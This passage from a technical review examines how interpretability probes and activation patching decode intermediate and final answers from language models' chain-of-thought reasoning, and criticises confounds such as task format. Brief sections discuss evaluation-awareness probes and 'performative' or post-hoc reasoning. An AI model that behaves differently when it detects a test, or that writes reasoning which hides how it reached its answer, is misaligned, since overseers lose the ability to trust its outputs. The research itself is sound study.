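Before the direct run wrote anything, they rotated its last hidden state to point along *d*. They also averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, which removes most of what is specific to any one question. On the two tasks with multi-step arithmetic, the accuracies were:

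| Accuracy (%), Llama / Qwen | GSM8K | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 9 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Direction averaged over the task | 32 / 44 | 48 / 44 |
| The question's own direction | 86 / 83 | 82 / 74 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 85 / 90 | 66 / 89 |

Across all 25 tasks, the averaged direction did no better than the direct prompt, so Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each direction is specific to its question. On these two tasks, however, the averaged direction produced 30 to 59 percent of the gain that the question's own direction did. An average over hundreds of questions can't contain the answer to each of them, so this part of the gain must come from something general, such as a signal to start calculating. This is consistent with Llama's outputs, which averaged 39 tokens per GSM8K question with the question's own direction, fewer than the 179 in ordinary reasoning but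 enough for several equations.

The rest of the gain does depend on the question, but it isn't clear that the model held the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to sort the hidden states, so they selected each direction for leading to the right answer. The effect of this selection is easiest to see on Boolean Expressions, where the only answers are true and false. Llama was right 100 percent of the time with the question's own direction and 7 percent with the mean of the unsuccessful states, while guessing would give about 50 percent. Both directions evidently specify an answer, and the experimenters' labels determine which is correct. For GSM8K, the same selection could favour states that start a useful calculation. In one case the output began "add $21 and $50", which already sets up the final step.

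Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of that prompt. Their linear probes predicted whether patching in a state would work, with an AUROC of 0.77 on GSM8K for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, but did not decode a value. Control tasks showed that the probes used more than a token's position in the reasoning, but didn't rule out that they detected what kind of word the model was about to write.

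### Changing the numbers in the text

Changing the written reasoning is another way to find out where a model gets its intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write out long multiplications in a fixed format, then replaced one number and let it continue. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. It then computes 9 × 7 + 2 = 65 to get the next digit. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4, the model used 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 and ended with 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if someone changed the value of a variable.

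The replacement worked less often in multiplication than in the grid task, mostly because the model took shortcuts. In 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave 7967 as the partial product. It seems to have copied the number, since multiplying by 1 requires no calculation.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models on multiplication solutions stripped of everything except numbers and symbols. These models did about as well as those trained on the full solutions, which shows that a model trained for one procedure can manage with the numbers alone. This is compatible with the patching result, where words worked better than numbers, because patching tests which hidden states can restart the reasoning in a model that was told to skip it.

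In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu applied a similar test to general-purpose models. They took reasoning of at least three steps that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On math problems they changed a number or an operator. On the other tasks they mostly inserted a false claim. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

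| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Jia and Mu conclude that models depend more on the written reasoning when a task is hard for them. The kind of change can't explain the whole pattern. With changed numbers, Gemma's error rate rose from 3.9 percent on GSM8K to 64.5 percent on the Multistep Arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With false claims, it rose from 6.5 to 18.6 percent. The reasoning model R1-Distill was affected much less and didn't follow the same order, although it had to pass a stricter filter on the number of steps.

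Gemma may still use its own text despite the low rate on GSM8K. Changing "16 - 3 = 13" to "16 + 3 = 13" leaves the 13 in place, so a model that continues from the 13 will get the right answer. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, the automatic labels put 44 percent of its continuations in the wrong-answer group, but two human annotators put 24 percent there. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 and 0 percent, so the order of the three benchmarks stays the same.

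Early changes caused more errors than late ones. Gemma's error rate was 33.5 percent when the change came a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5 percent when it came three quarters of the way through. Early tokens also had more effect in the patching experiment, but here part of the reason is that an early error has more steps left to affect.

Jia and Mu predicted wrong answers best with a probe at layer 28 of Gemma's 42 layers. When they pushed the hidden states at layer 21 along a direction found by a probe, the responses hardly changed. Of the 726 cases where Gemma had ignored the change, none switched. When they pushed along eight directions at once with the greatest strength, 14 of 57 wrong-answer cases switched. So a layer where a probe works isn't necessarily one where the outcome can be controlled.

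### Held in a state or fetched from the text

A model doesn't have to keep an intermediate result in any particular hidden state if later tokens can look it up in the text. Replacing the written number helps to show whether the model uses the text or a hidden state. Suppose the model has written "16 - 3 =" and is about to write 13, which the late layers at the equals sign already hold. If an experimenter writes 14 instead, the state at the equals sign doesn't change, because it depends only on the tokens before the 14. If the model continues with 14 - 4 = 10, it has taken the number from the text. If it continues with 13 - 4 = 9, it has either used the earlier state or done the subtraction again.

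In most of Zhu and colleagues' grid problems, and in multiplications such as 8493 × 7, the model took the number from the text. A plausible reason is that if a value only becomes readable around layer 20, later tokens can fetch it from that state only in the layers above. Once the model has written the number, however, its token carries the value from the first layer on, so the next calculation can use every layer.

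*The Kinetics of Reasoning* probed for the final answer in two models, one trained to write reasoning and one trained to answer directly, and found a layer pattern that fits this account. In the direct model, probes couldn't decode the answer in the early layers, and accuracy rose gradually towards the output. In the reasoning model, with the reasoning already in its context, accuracy was high at every layer. A gradual rise suggests that the model is computing the value at the probed token, while high accuracy from the lowest layers suggests that the value came from the text.

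*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched attention directly, copying the outputs of attention heads (the parallel units that fetch information from other tokens) from step-by-step runs into direct-answer runs. The direct-answer runs then behaved more like the step-by-step ones, which shows that what the heads fetch affects the answer. As with patching whole hidden states, though, the heads could be passing on intermediate values, a signal to reason in steps, or both.

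When Gemma reaches the right answer despite a changed number, it is equally unclear where that answer comes from. The state before the changed number may still hold the original value, or Gemma could recalculate it from the question. Blocking attention to that state and to the question in turn would show which one the model uses.

Free-form reasoning needs this kind of test more than fixed formats do, because it often leaves results out. If the model writes only "so she has 9 eggs to sell", the text contains no 13 for it to attend to. The model may have formed 13 in the middle layers just before writing 9, stored it earlier at a word such as "muffins", or subtracted 7 from 16 and never formed it. A probe that finds 13 at "muffins" would suggest that the model stored it there, but only blocking attention from later tokens to "muffins" would show whether the model relied on it. Zhang and colleagues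 have applied attention knockout to theorems and parameters in labelled stages. Doing the same for intermediate values in free prose would first require locating each unwritten step.

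## When a probe reads the format instead of the result

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that separates intermediate results from numbers the question supplies, using the hidden state just before each number. In the training traces, every result follows an equals sign, as in "16 - 3 = 13", and every supplied number follows a word, as in "She eats 3". A probe that detects results would get every training example right, but so would a probe that only detects equals signs. To find out which one the training produced, the researcher needs the other two combinations:

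| | After an equals sign | After a word |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "16 - 3 = 13" (in training) | "which leaves 13" (new) |
| Supplied number | "eggs per day = 16" (new) | "She eats 3" (in training) |

On the new combinations, the result detector is always right and the equals-sign detector is always wrong. More training examples of the old kinds, cross-validation, or shuffled labels wouldn't separate the two. This problem is called format confounding.

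A simple model shows which feature the probe will follow. Let *r* be 1 for a result and -1 for a supplied number, and let *f* be 1 after an equals sign and -1 after a word. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = r\,u + f\,v + \text{noise}$$

where the vector *u* encodes being a result and *v* encodes the equals sign. In training, *r* always equals *f*, so the probe only ever meets the sum *u* + *v*. If the noise is the same in all directions, the best weights point along that sum. On the new combinations, *f* is the opposite of *r*, and apart from noise the score is

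$$(u+v)^\top (r\,u - r\,v) = r\,(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2)$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the hidden state more. If that is the equals sign, it gets the new combinations wrong.

Probes for values are less prone to this problem than probes for labels such as correctness, step number or type of reasoning, which more often change together with the surrounding text. In Kudo and colleagues' problems, the same layout occurs with many different digits, so a probe can't use the layout to choose the digit. The risk there is poor performance on other text rather than an inflated original score.

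### Regressing out the format

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each benchmark was meant to represent one mode of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing necessary conclusions), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observations) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the mode with 100 percent accuracy.

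Each mode came from its own benchmark, so the labels "deduction" and "LogiQA" mark the same examples. The benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. Sahoo and colleagues are right that the perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model has separate modes of reasoning.

They also claim that format explains the entire separation. To test this, they used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the hidden states from each question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on the remainders. These probes were right about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

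But accuracy would have fallen whether or not the hidden states contained a reasoning signal. Suppose one entry of the hidden state recorded the mode perfectly, with 2 for deduction, 5 for induction and 9 for abduction. A regression on the benchmark would predict exactly these numbers, and subtracting them would leave 0 for every question. The probe's accuracy would then drop to chance even though the original hidden state contained the signal.

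*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves the general result. No linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class *k* has the same mean hidden state:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y = k] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every } k$$

Regressing the label out of the hidden states subtracts each class's mean, which makes the class means equal. (Ridge regression leaves a small difference because of its penalty.) If a linear probe then scores at chance on the data used for the removal, it does so by construction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about audits of image models.

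When format and label are merely correlated, the regression removes part of the signal. In the model above, let *ρ* be the correlation between *r* and *f*, with both values of each equally common. Subtracting the best linear prediction from *f* leaves

$$h - f\,(v + \rho\,u) = (r - \rho f)\,u + \text{noise}$$

The average difference between results and supplied numbers shrinks to $1-\rho^2$ of its original size. If 90 percent of results but 10 percent of supplied numbers follow an equals sign, *ρ* is 0.8 and 36 percent of the difference remains. This remainder still depends on the format, because *f* now multiplies *u*.

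He and colleagues found both effects in chest X-rays, where a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis, a collapsed lung. Removing the tube information across all images made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing only the tube-related differences between patients with the same diagnosis recovered most of the loss. This method needs images with and without a tube for each diagnosis. Sahoo and colleagues had no equivalent data because no benchmark covered two modes of reasoning.

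Regressing out confounds can also inflate a score. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, predictions of test scores improved after sex, age and education were regressed out. The paper attributes this to a leak described in *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023), where the removal procedure itself passes information about the removed variables to the predictor. If a probe still works after such a regression, part of its score may therefore come from the procedure.

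The other experiments by Sahoo and colleagues don't settle the matter. The probe remained nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, so it can't be telling those two apart by the number of options. They report 33.3 percent accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options, but it could have reached 66.7 percent by answering "abduction" for two options and either of the other modes for four. They acknowledge that including the benchmark among the features may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a regression without it to future work.

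They also compared the text of the model's solutions with descriptions of the three modes. The closest description matched the intended mode 42.5 percent of the time, which they call only slightly above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. But with several hundred solutions, the difference is about five standard errors. It could reflect a change in how the model reasons or the different subjects of the questions. In a third test, they shifted hidden states from one mode towards another, and the model then solved 40.0 percent of the questions it had got wrong, compared with 31.7 percent when they shifted the states in random directions. They used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out an effect.

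Sahoo and colleagues took the hidden states for all their probes from the last token of the input, before the model had written any chain of thought. For decoding intermediate results, their study mainly shows what to avoid. In problems that only subtract, for example, the results get smaller with each step, so regressing out the step number would also remove some of the information about their values.

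### Training on both formats

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) filled all four cells of the table for a different label, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had looked for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and user requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova therefore had DeepSeek V3 rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning, as evaluation prompts without a benchmark layout.

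The probes read the last token of each prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. This table gives the percentage of prompts they classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

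A perfect probe would score 100 in the first two columns and 0 in the last two. The first probe instead classified almost every prompt by its layout, although Devbunova had matched the lengths of its training prompts. Rewriting the user requests in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formality.

DeepSeek filled in answers in some of the first rewrites, which nearly hid part of the problem. The probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation at first, but 94 to 95 percent after Devbunova removed the answers. Anyone who has a model convert reasoning traces into another format needs to check for such additions.

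Training on both formats is a stronger remedy than regression because it leaves the hidden states unchanged. If all four combinations of result and format are equally common, *r* and *f* are uncorrelated. The mean difference between the two labels is then 2*u*, with no contribution from *v*, and a probe that relies only on format is right half the time. The probe can find a linear signal for the label if the hidden states contain one, and otherwise stays near 50 percent. Regressing out a feature identical to the label gives a score near chance whether or not the signal is present.

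Pairing removes only the confound that the pairs control for, though. All of Devbunova's deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The second probe was tested on new prompts from the same four sets, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept, but it classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of prompts for testing safety, as evaluation. The probe evidently doesn't recognise tests in general.

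For intermediate results, pairing is simpler, because the same question can have a solution in each format. If each value appears equally often in both formats in the training data, as in "16 - 3 = 13" and "which leaves 13", a probe cannot predict the value from the format. Solutions in a third format, such as a numbered list, could then serve as the test.

In a second kind of pair, the format stays the same and the value changes. *Before the Choice* (2026) used two situations that differed only in which of two options led to a reward and which to a dead end, so a probe had to change its prediction to be right in both. In the egg problem, the researcher could change the number of eggs Janet eats from 3 to 4 and keep every other word the same. A probe that decodes the result should then predict 12 in both formats.

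Pairing can remove a lot of data. *Confounds in neuroimaging*, a paper on decoding from brain scans, gives the example of matching men and women by physical strength, which would discard many of the strongest and weakest people. With reasoning traces, the researcher would lose every result that appears in only one format, such as the 13 missing from "16 - 3 - 4 = 9". The remaining results may be easier to decode.

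When pairs are unavailable, a control that Mehrafarin and Konstas used for position could be adapted to format. They shuffled the true labels among hidden states at the same position in the reasoning, trained a control probe on them, and subtracted its AUROC from that of the real probe. Shuffling labels within each format instead would measure how well the format alone predicts the label. If each format has only one label, shuffling changes nothing and the control scores as well as the real probe, which indicates that the data can't be used to tell whether the probe reads the result or the format.

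### How an instruction changes the probe

A probe's weights can also change when the task stays the same and only the surrounding prompt changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "37 + 15 = 52." Each probe's weight vector is called a truth direction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B each statement either alone or with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, and probed the last token.

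The two prompts produced directions with low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers, and the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles. The directions for arithmetic were more alike in the last layers. Probes trained on bare statements also transferred better for arithmetic than for facts. When the prompt changed, their AUROC on arithmetic fell but didn't collapse, while their AUROC on facts dropped sharply at some layers.

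An appendix suggests that the question alone doesn't cause the change. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, though less than the real question did.

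One possible explanation is that "Answer:" changes what the model is about to write. After the question and the cue, the next token is probably a verdict such as "Yes" or "No", and the probe may be reading that verdict. After a bare statement, the model has no verdict to write. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the model's outputs, so their results can't confirm this. If this explanation is right, the two prompts differ in the same way as "=" and "muffins" in the egg problem, so wording alone doesn't account for the change of direction.

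The wording of the statement mattered too. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. They had probably learned whether the city is in the country named, and a match makes an ordinary statement true but a negated one false. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. A near-perfect score on one wording therefore doesn't show that the intended information is available at that layer. The same caution applies to the earliest layer where a fixed-format probe can read a value.

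Checking some of the equations required intermediate results that the text didn't state, such as 52 and 4 for "(37 + 15)/(12 - 8) = 13". Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on those with two and worse still on those with three. Training on two operations didn't help much, and the AUROC on equations with three was below 0.65. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. But their probes decoded whether the whole equation was true, not the 52 or the 4. The model may have computed 52 and failed to use it, or never computed it.

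### A model's own reasoning and a paraphrase

The hidden states also vary with the source of the reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine reasoning models partway through and let each model continue. In one condition, Qwen 2.5 32B paraphrased everything the model had written so far, with instructions to preserve all information and the order of the steps. The other conditions changed only the latest step, for example by inserting a false fact or a passage from Wikipedia.

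They then trained linear probes to distinguish altered from unaltered reasoning. For each kind of alteration, they used 600 altered and 600 unaltered traces, 960 for training and 240 for testing, and took the hidden state after a blank line at the end of the text. For paraphrased reasoning, accuracy reached 0.996 in the later layers, or one mistake in 240, well above the accuracy for most other alterations. Von Recum and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same content in another style.

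The result shows that the hidden state at the blank line contains information about style, but not that the content of the steps has a different form there. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, for instance, so a classifier given only the words might also have separated the two sets. Paraphrasing also changed all the text up to that point, so the probe had more differences to detect than if a single step had been altered. The content wasn't always the same either, since GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled math paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

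A style probe can be almost perfect even if the model represents values in exactly the same way across styles. For instance, paraphrasing might only add a constant offset in a direction that doesn't affect the value probe. Testing whether a value probe transfers between styles would show whether the representation stays the same, but von Recum and colleagues didn't decode any values.

The change of style did affect what the models wrote next. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning by an average of 22 to 62 percent in seven of the nine models and made it several times as long in the other two. It also reduced the number of correct answers more consistently than any other alteration, although most answers remained correct.

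Some studies give a model rewritten or templated reasoning, as Ye and colleagues probably did when they decoded bracket depth. If a probe trained on a model's own prose fails on equations that another model wrote, the cause could be the format or the change of author. To separate the two, the other model can also rewrite the original prose as different prose. Comparing the two prose versions shows the effect of the rewriting, and comparing the rewritten prose with the equations shows the effect of the format.

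A probe for errors can also score well by detecting edits if the correct traces are the model's own and the wrong ones were edited by a second model. Having that second model rewrite a step in the correct traces too, without introducing an error, would remove this shortcut.

Templates can also add a statement of the result that the original reasoning lacked. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) measured the effect of such statements on a model's final answers. The model was right 16.7 percent of the time when given reasoning steps that didn't end in a stated answer. Adding a sentence that gave the correct answer after the same steps raised this to 56.7 percent. When the added sentence gave a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer in 61.7 percent of trials and was never right. A template that ends each step with "Result: 13" could have the same effect on intermediate results. A probe placed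 after that line may then decode only a copy of the written result.

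## What can be decoded when the model revises itself

Suppose a model solves the egg problem like this:

> She eats 3 of the 16 eggs, so she has 13 to sell. Wait, what about the muffins? Let me add up what she uses instead: 3 + 4 = 7, and 16 - 7 = 9. So she sells 9 eggs and makes 18 dollars.

A researcher wants a probe to predict the number of eggs for sale. There are four possible labels, and they disagree for most of the trace:

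| Point in the trace | Value under consideration | Value last written | Correct value | Value finally kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before "13" | 13 | none | 9 | 9 |
| after "13 to sell" | 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| after "muffins?" | unclear | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| just before the first "9" | 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| after "sells 9 eggs" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The text doesn't show whether, after "muffins?", the model is still representing 13 or has already computed 9. The last two columns agree only because the model ends up with the right number. If it had gone back to 13, they would differ at every point. The number 13 is correct for the eggs left after breakfast, so an annotator has to infer from "to sell" that the model meant a different quantity and made a mistake.

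In a fixed-format chain such as `<<16-3=13>> <<13-4=9>> <<9*2=18>>`, the model writes each result once and never corrects it, so the written value is also the value it keeps. If the arithmetic is right, it is also the correct value. A probe can then be right every time without showing whether it has learned to predict the written, kept or correct value. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan separated the written digit from the correct one by collecting wrong sums, but the written digit was still the one the model kept.

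Also, when a model can revise its reasoning, a correct final answer doesn't show that the earlier steps were correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this point about training models to grade reasoning, since a successful trace may contain errors that the model later corrects. Errors can also go uncorrected. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the models gave the right final answer with the error still in the text, and they explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. The last intermediate value a model writes can therefore be wrong and never withdrawn, yet not determine the answer.

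### Whether an answer along the way is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, decoded whether "intermediate answers" were correct in the free-form reasoning of six models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They use this term for attempts to answer the whole problem. If the model above had written "26 dollars" before "Wait", 26 would be an intermediate answer, but 13 would not.

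They divided each trace into chunks, starting a new one at paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each chunk and judged whether it was correct. The probe, a small neural network that often turned out to need no hidden layer, read the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with KnowLogic as a set of logic questions and AIME as a set of competition math problems:

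| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The best probe, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, scored above 0.9. Zhang and colleagues write that every probe scored above 0.7 on its own dataset, but their table lists 0.67 for KnowLogic.

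Probes can therefore decode correctness from free-form reasoning to a useful degree, at least when they are trained on such reasoning. This suggests that refitting Sun and colleagues' correctness predictor on free text could have recovered much of the performance it lost there, although the two studies used different models and probed different positions.

A probe could get part of such a score without assessing the answer. Recognising a hard problem already helps to predict a wrong answer, and the style of the reasoning may help too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3 8B wrote for AIME problems. Correct traces often contained an early, isolated repair, while in wrong ones the more serious revisions tended to continue and cluster late. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers, such as 18 and the abandoned 26, at similar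 positions within one trace.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the probe could predict correctness before the model wrote the answer. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a chunk and 69 percent halfway, and it peaked at 79 percent. But the model often uses a chunk to recheck an answer it has already given. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues show a trace in which Qwen3 32B checks the same answer, 16, thirteen times without changing it. A probe applied early in the tenth check could predict whether the next answer is correct by detecting whether the ninth was. Evidence that the probe can predict the correctness of a new answer would have to come from chunks where the answer changes.

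### The final answer during the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the free-form reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B to decode which of four options each model would finally choose. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Their probe combines the hidden states of all tokens so far. In its simplest form, such an attention probe learns a vector *q* that decides how much each token counts:

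$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \Big(W \sum_i a_i h_i + b\Big)_k, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q^\top h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}}$$

For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the attention probe was right 87.98 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe on a single token reached 31.85 percent, not much better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. However, they trained the linear probe with settings chosen for the attention probe, and it might have done better with others. The learning rate made a large difference for the attention probe, which scored only about 25.5 percent at the lowest rate they tried.

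An attention probe can draw on the hidden states of every token up to a given point, so if one early token holds the answer, the probe can keep decoding it for the rest of the trace. Successful decoding halfway through therefore shows that the answer is somewhere in the first half, but not necessarily in the current hidden state.

On MMLU-Redux, the final answer could be decoded well above chance from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA, where the probes had been trained on MMLU-Redux, decoding accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. Average decoding accuracy on MMLU-Redux also rose with model size, from 55 percent for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73 percent for one with 32 billion.

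Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with a text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tried to predict from the reasoning so far which option the model would choose. On MMLU-Redux, the reader lagged far behind the probes at first, so they call much of that reasoning performative, meaning that the model writes as if it were still deciding. But they told the reader not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. The gap therefore shows that R1 hadn't yet stated its answer, but not that the hidden states revealed more about its choice than the question did. A reader allowed to answer the question might have predicted R1's choice just as early.

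In one of their examples, R1 revises its answer to a question about Python. The probe was about 90 percent confident in option B until step 38, where R1's reasoning brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. Both the text and the probe then switched to another option. The probe was trained to predict the final answer at every position, but before step 38 it predicted the option R1 was considering at the time. It could hardly have predicted the final answer that early, because R1's reasoning had not yet brought up the difference. Training a probe on final answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it predicts the final answer when the model revises itself.

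It is less clear whether such switches usually coincide with words like "Wait". According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and similar turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the paper's numbers support a weaker claim. In the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses where the probe stayed at least 90 percent confident throughout, R1 still produced turning points at about half the rate of the other responses (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045).

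Within a response, reconsiderations did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA, and the results changed with the window size. It is therefore unclear whether a probe on the egg trace should switch from 13 to 9 before "Wait", at "muffins?" or only during the new calculation.

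Researchers can also define a revision without looking at the words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts one when a model favours one answer for at least three consecutive steps, then another for at least three, and gives the second as its final answer. The models did this in 32 percent of cases, and 52 percent of these revisions led to the correct answer. These models reason in internal vectors and write no text, but researchers could apply the same rule to a probe's predictions along a written chain of thought.

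### The final answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) decoded the final answer from the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four tasks with yes-or-no answers. Four solved examples gave the models a reasoning pattern to follow, so the traces were less free-form than those of R1.

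Their probe needs almost no training. It takes the mean hidden state of the questions a model went on to answer "yes", subtracts the mean for "no", and scores a new hidden state by its cosine similarity to the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \cos(h, w)$$

These are averages of their results over the five models:

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) | AUROC before reasoning |
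|---|---|---|
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | -0.2 | 0.996 |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 9.7 | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues say the score for logic is low because the models need reasoning on that task and work out the answer only while writing. This explanation fits the averages only roughly, since reasoning helped almost as much on the sports task. It fits the individual models worse. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, 24.2 points, but also had the highest AUROC there, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. The smaller model's accuracy was about 62 percent, so it may have answered many logic questions almost at random, which no probe can predict.

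What can be decoded probably also depends on the kind of answer. When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to their probe directions, they mostly found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronisms. A sentence can suggest such a concept as soon as the model has read it, but judging whether a conclusion follows requires combining several premises.

An answer that can be decoded this early isn't necessarily final, so the researchers' term for these answers, "pre-committed", is too strong. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, which suggests that the models often didn't need the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where the AUROC was nearly perfect.

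Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso also added a multiple of *w* to the hidden states while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction at right angles to *w*. Another version of the abstract, for *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that over 50 percent of answers changed. That figure means little alone, because strong random changes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing would. The intervention also acted on the tokens of the answer itself, so it doesn't show that the state before the reasoning determined the outcome. On the one reasoning model they tested, decoding worked to some extent, but the intervention had little effect.

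### Early answers and short horizons

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models plan far less than the whole solution in advance, even if their final answers are decodable before the reasoning starts. They tested Qwen3 32B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that they had trained to reason on the same 12 tasks. Their probe passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, so it can predict any token.

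In the Parity task, the model has to decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probability that the probe gave to the correct answer stayed at about 0.5 until the last digit. It then rose from 0.51 to 0.97 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.94 for Qwen3 32B. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, by contrast, accuracy jumped near the beginning of the reasoning.

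The probes could decode only a little of the upcoming text. In the trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Early hidden states were also poor predictors of how long the reasoning would be, except in tasks where the length depends on the length of the question.

The results on final answers are compatible once we compare the tasks:

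| Study | Task | Options | When the final answer is decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Anachronisms | 2 | almost perfectly before the reasoning |
| Cox and colleagues | Logic | 2 | partly before the reasoning |
| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU-Redux | 4 | well above chance from the start |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA | 4 | gradually during the reasoning |
| Xu and colleagues | MMLU | 4 | roughly, near the start |
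| Xu and colleagues | Parity | 2 | after the last digit |

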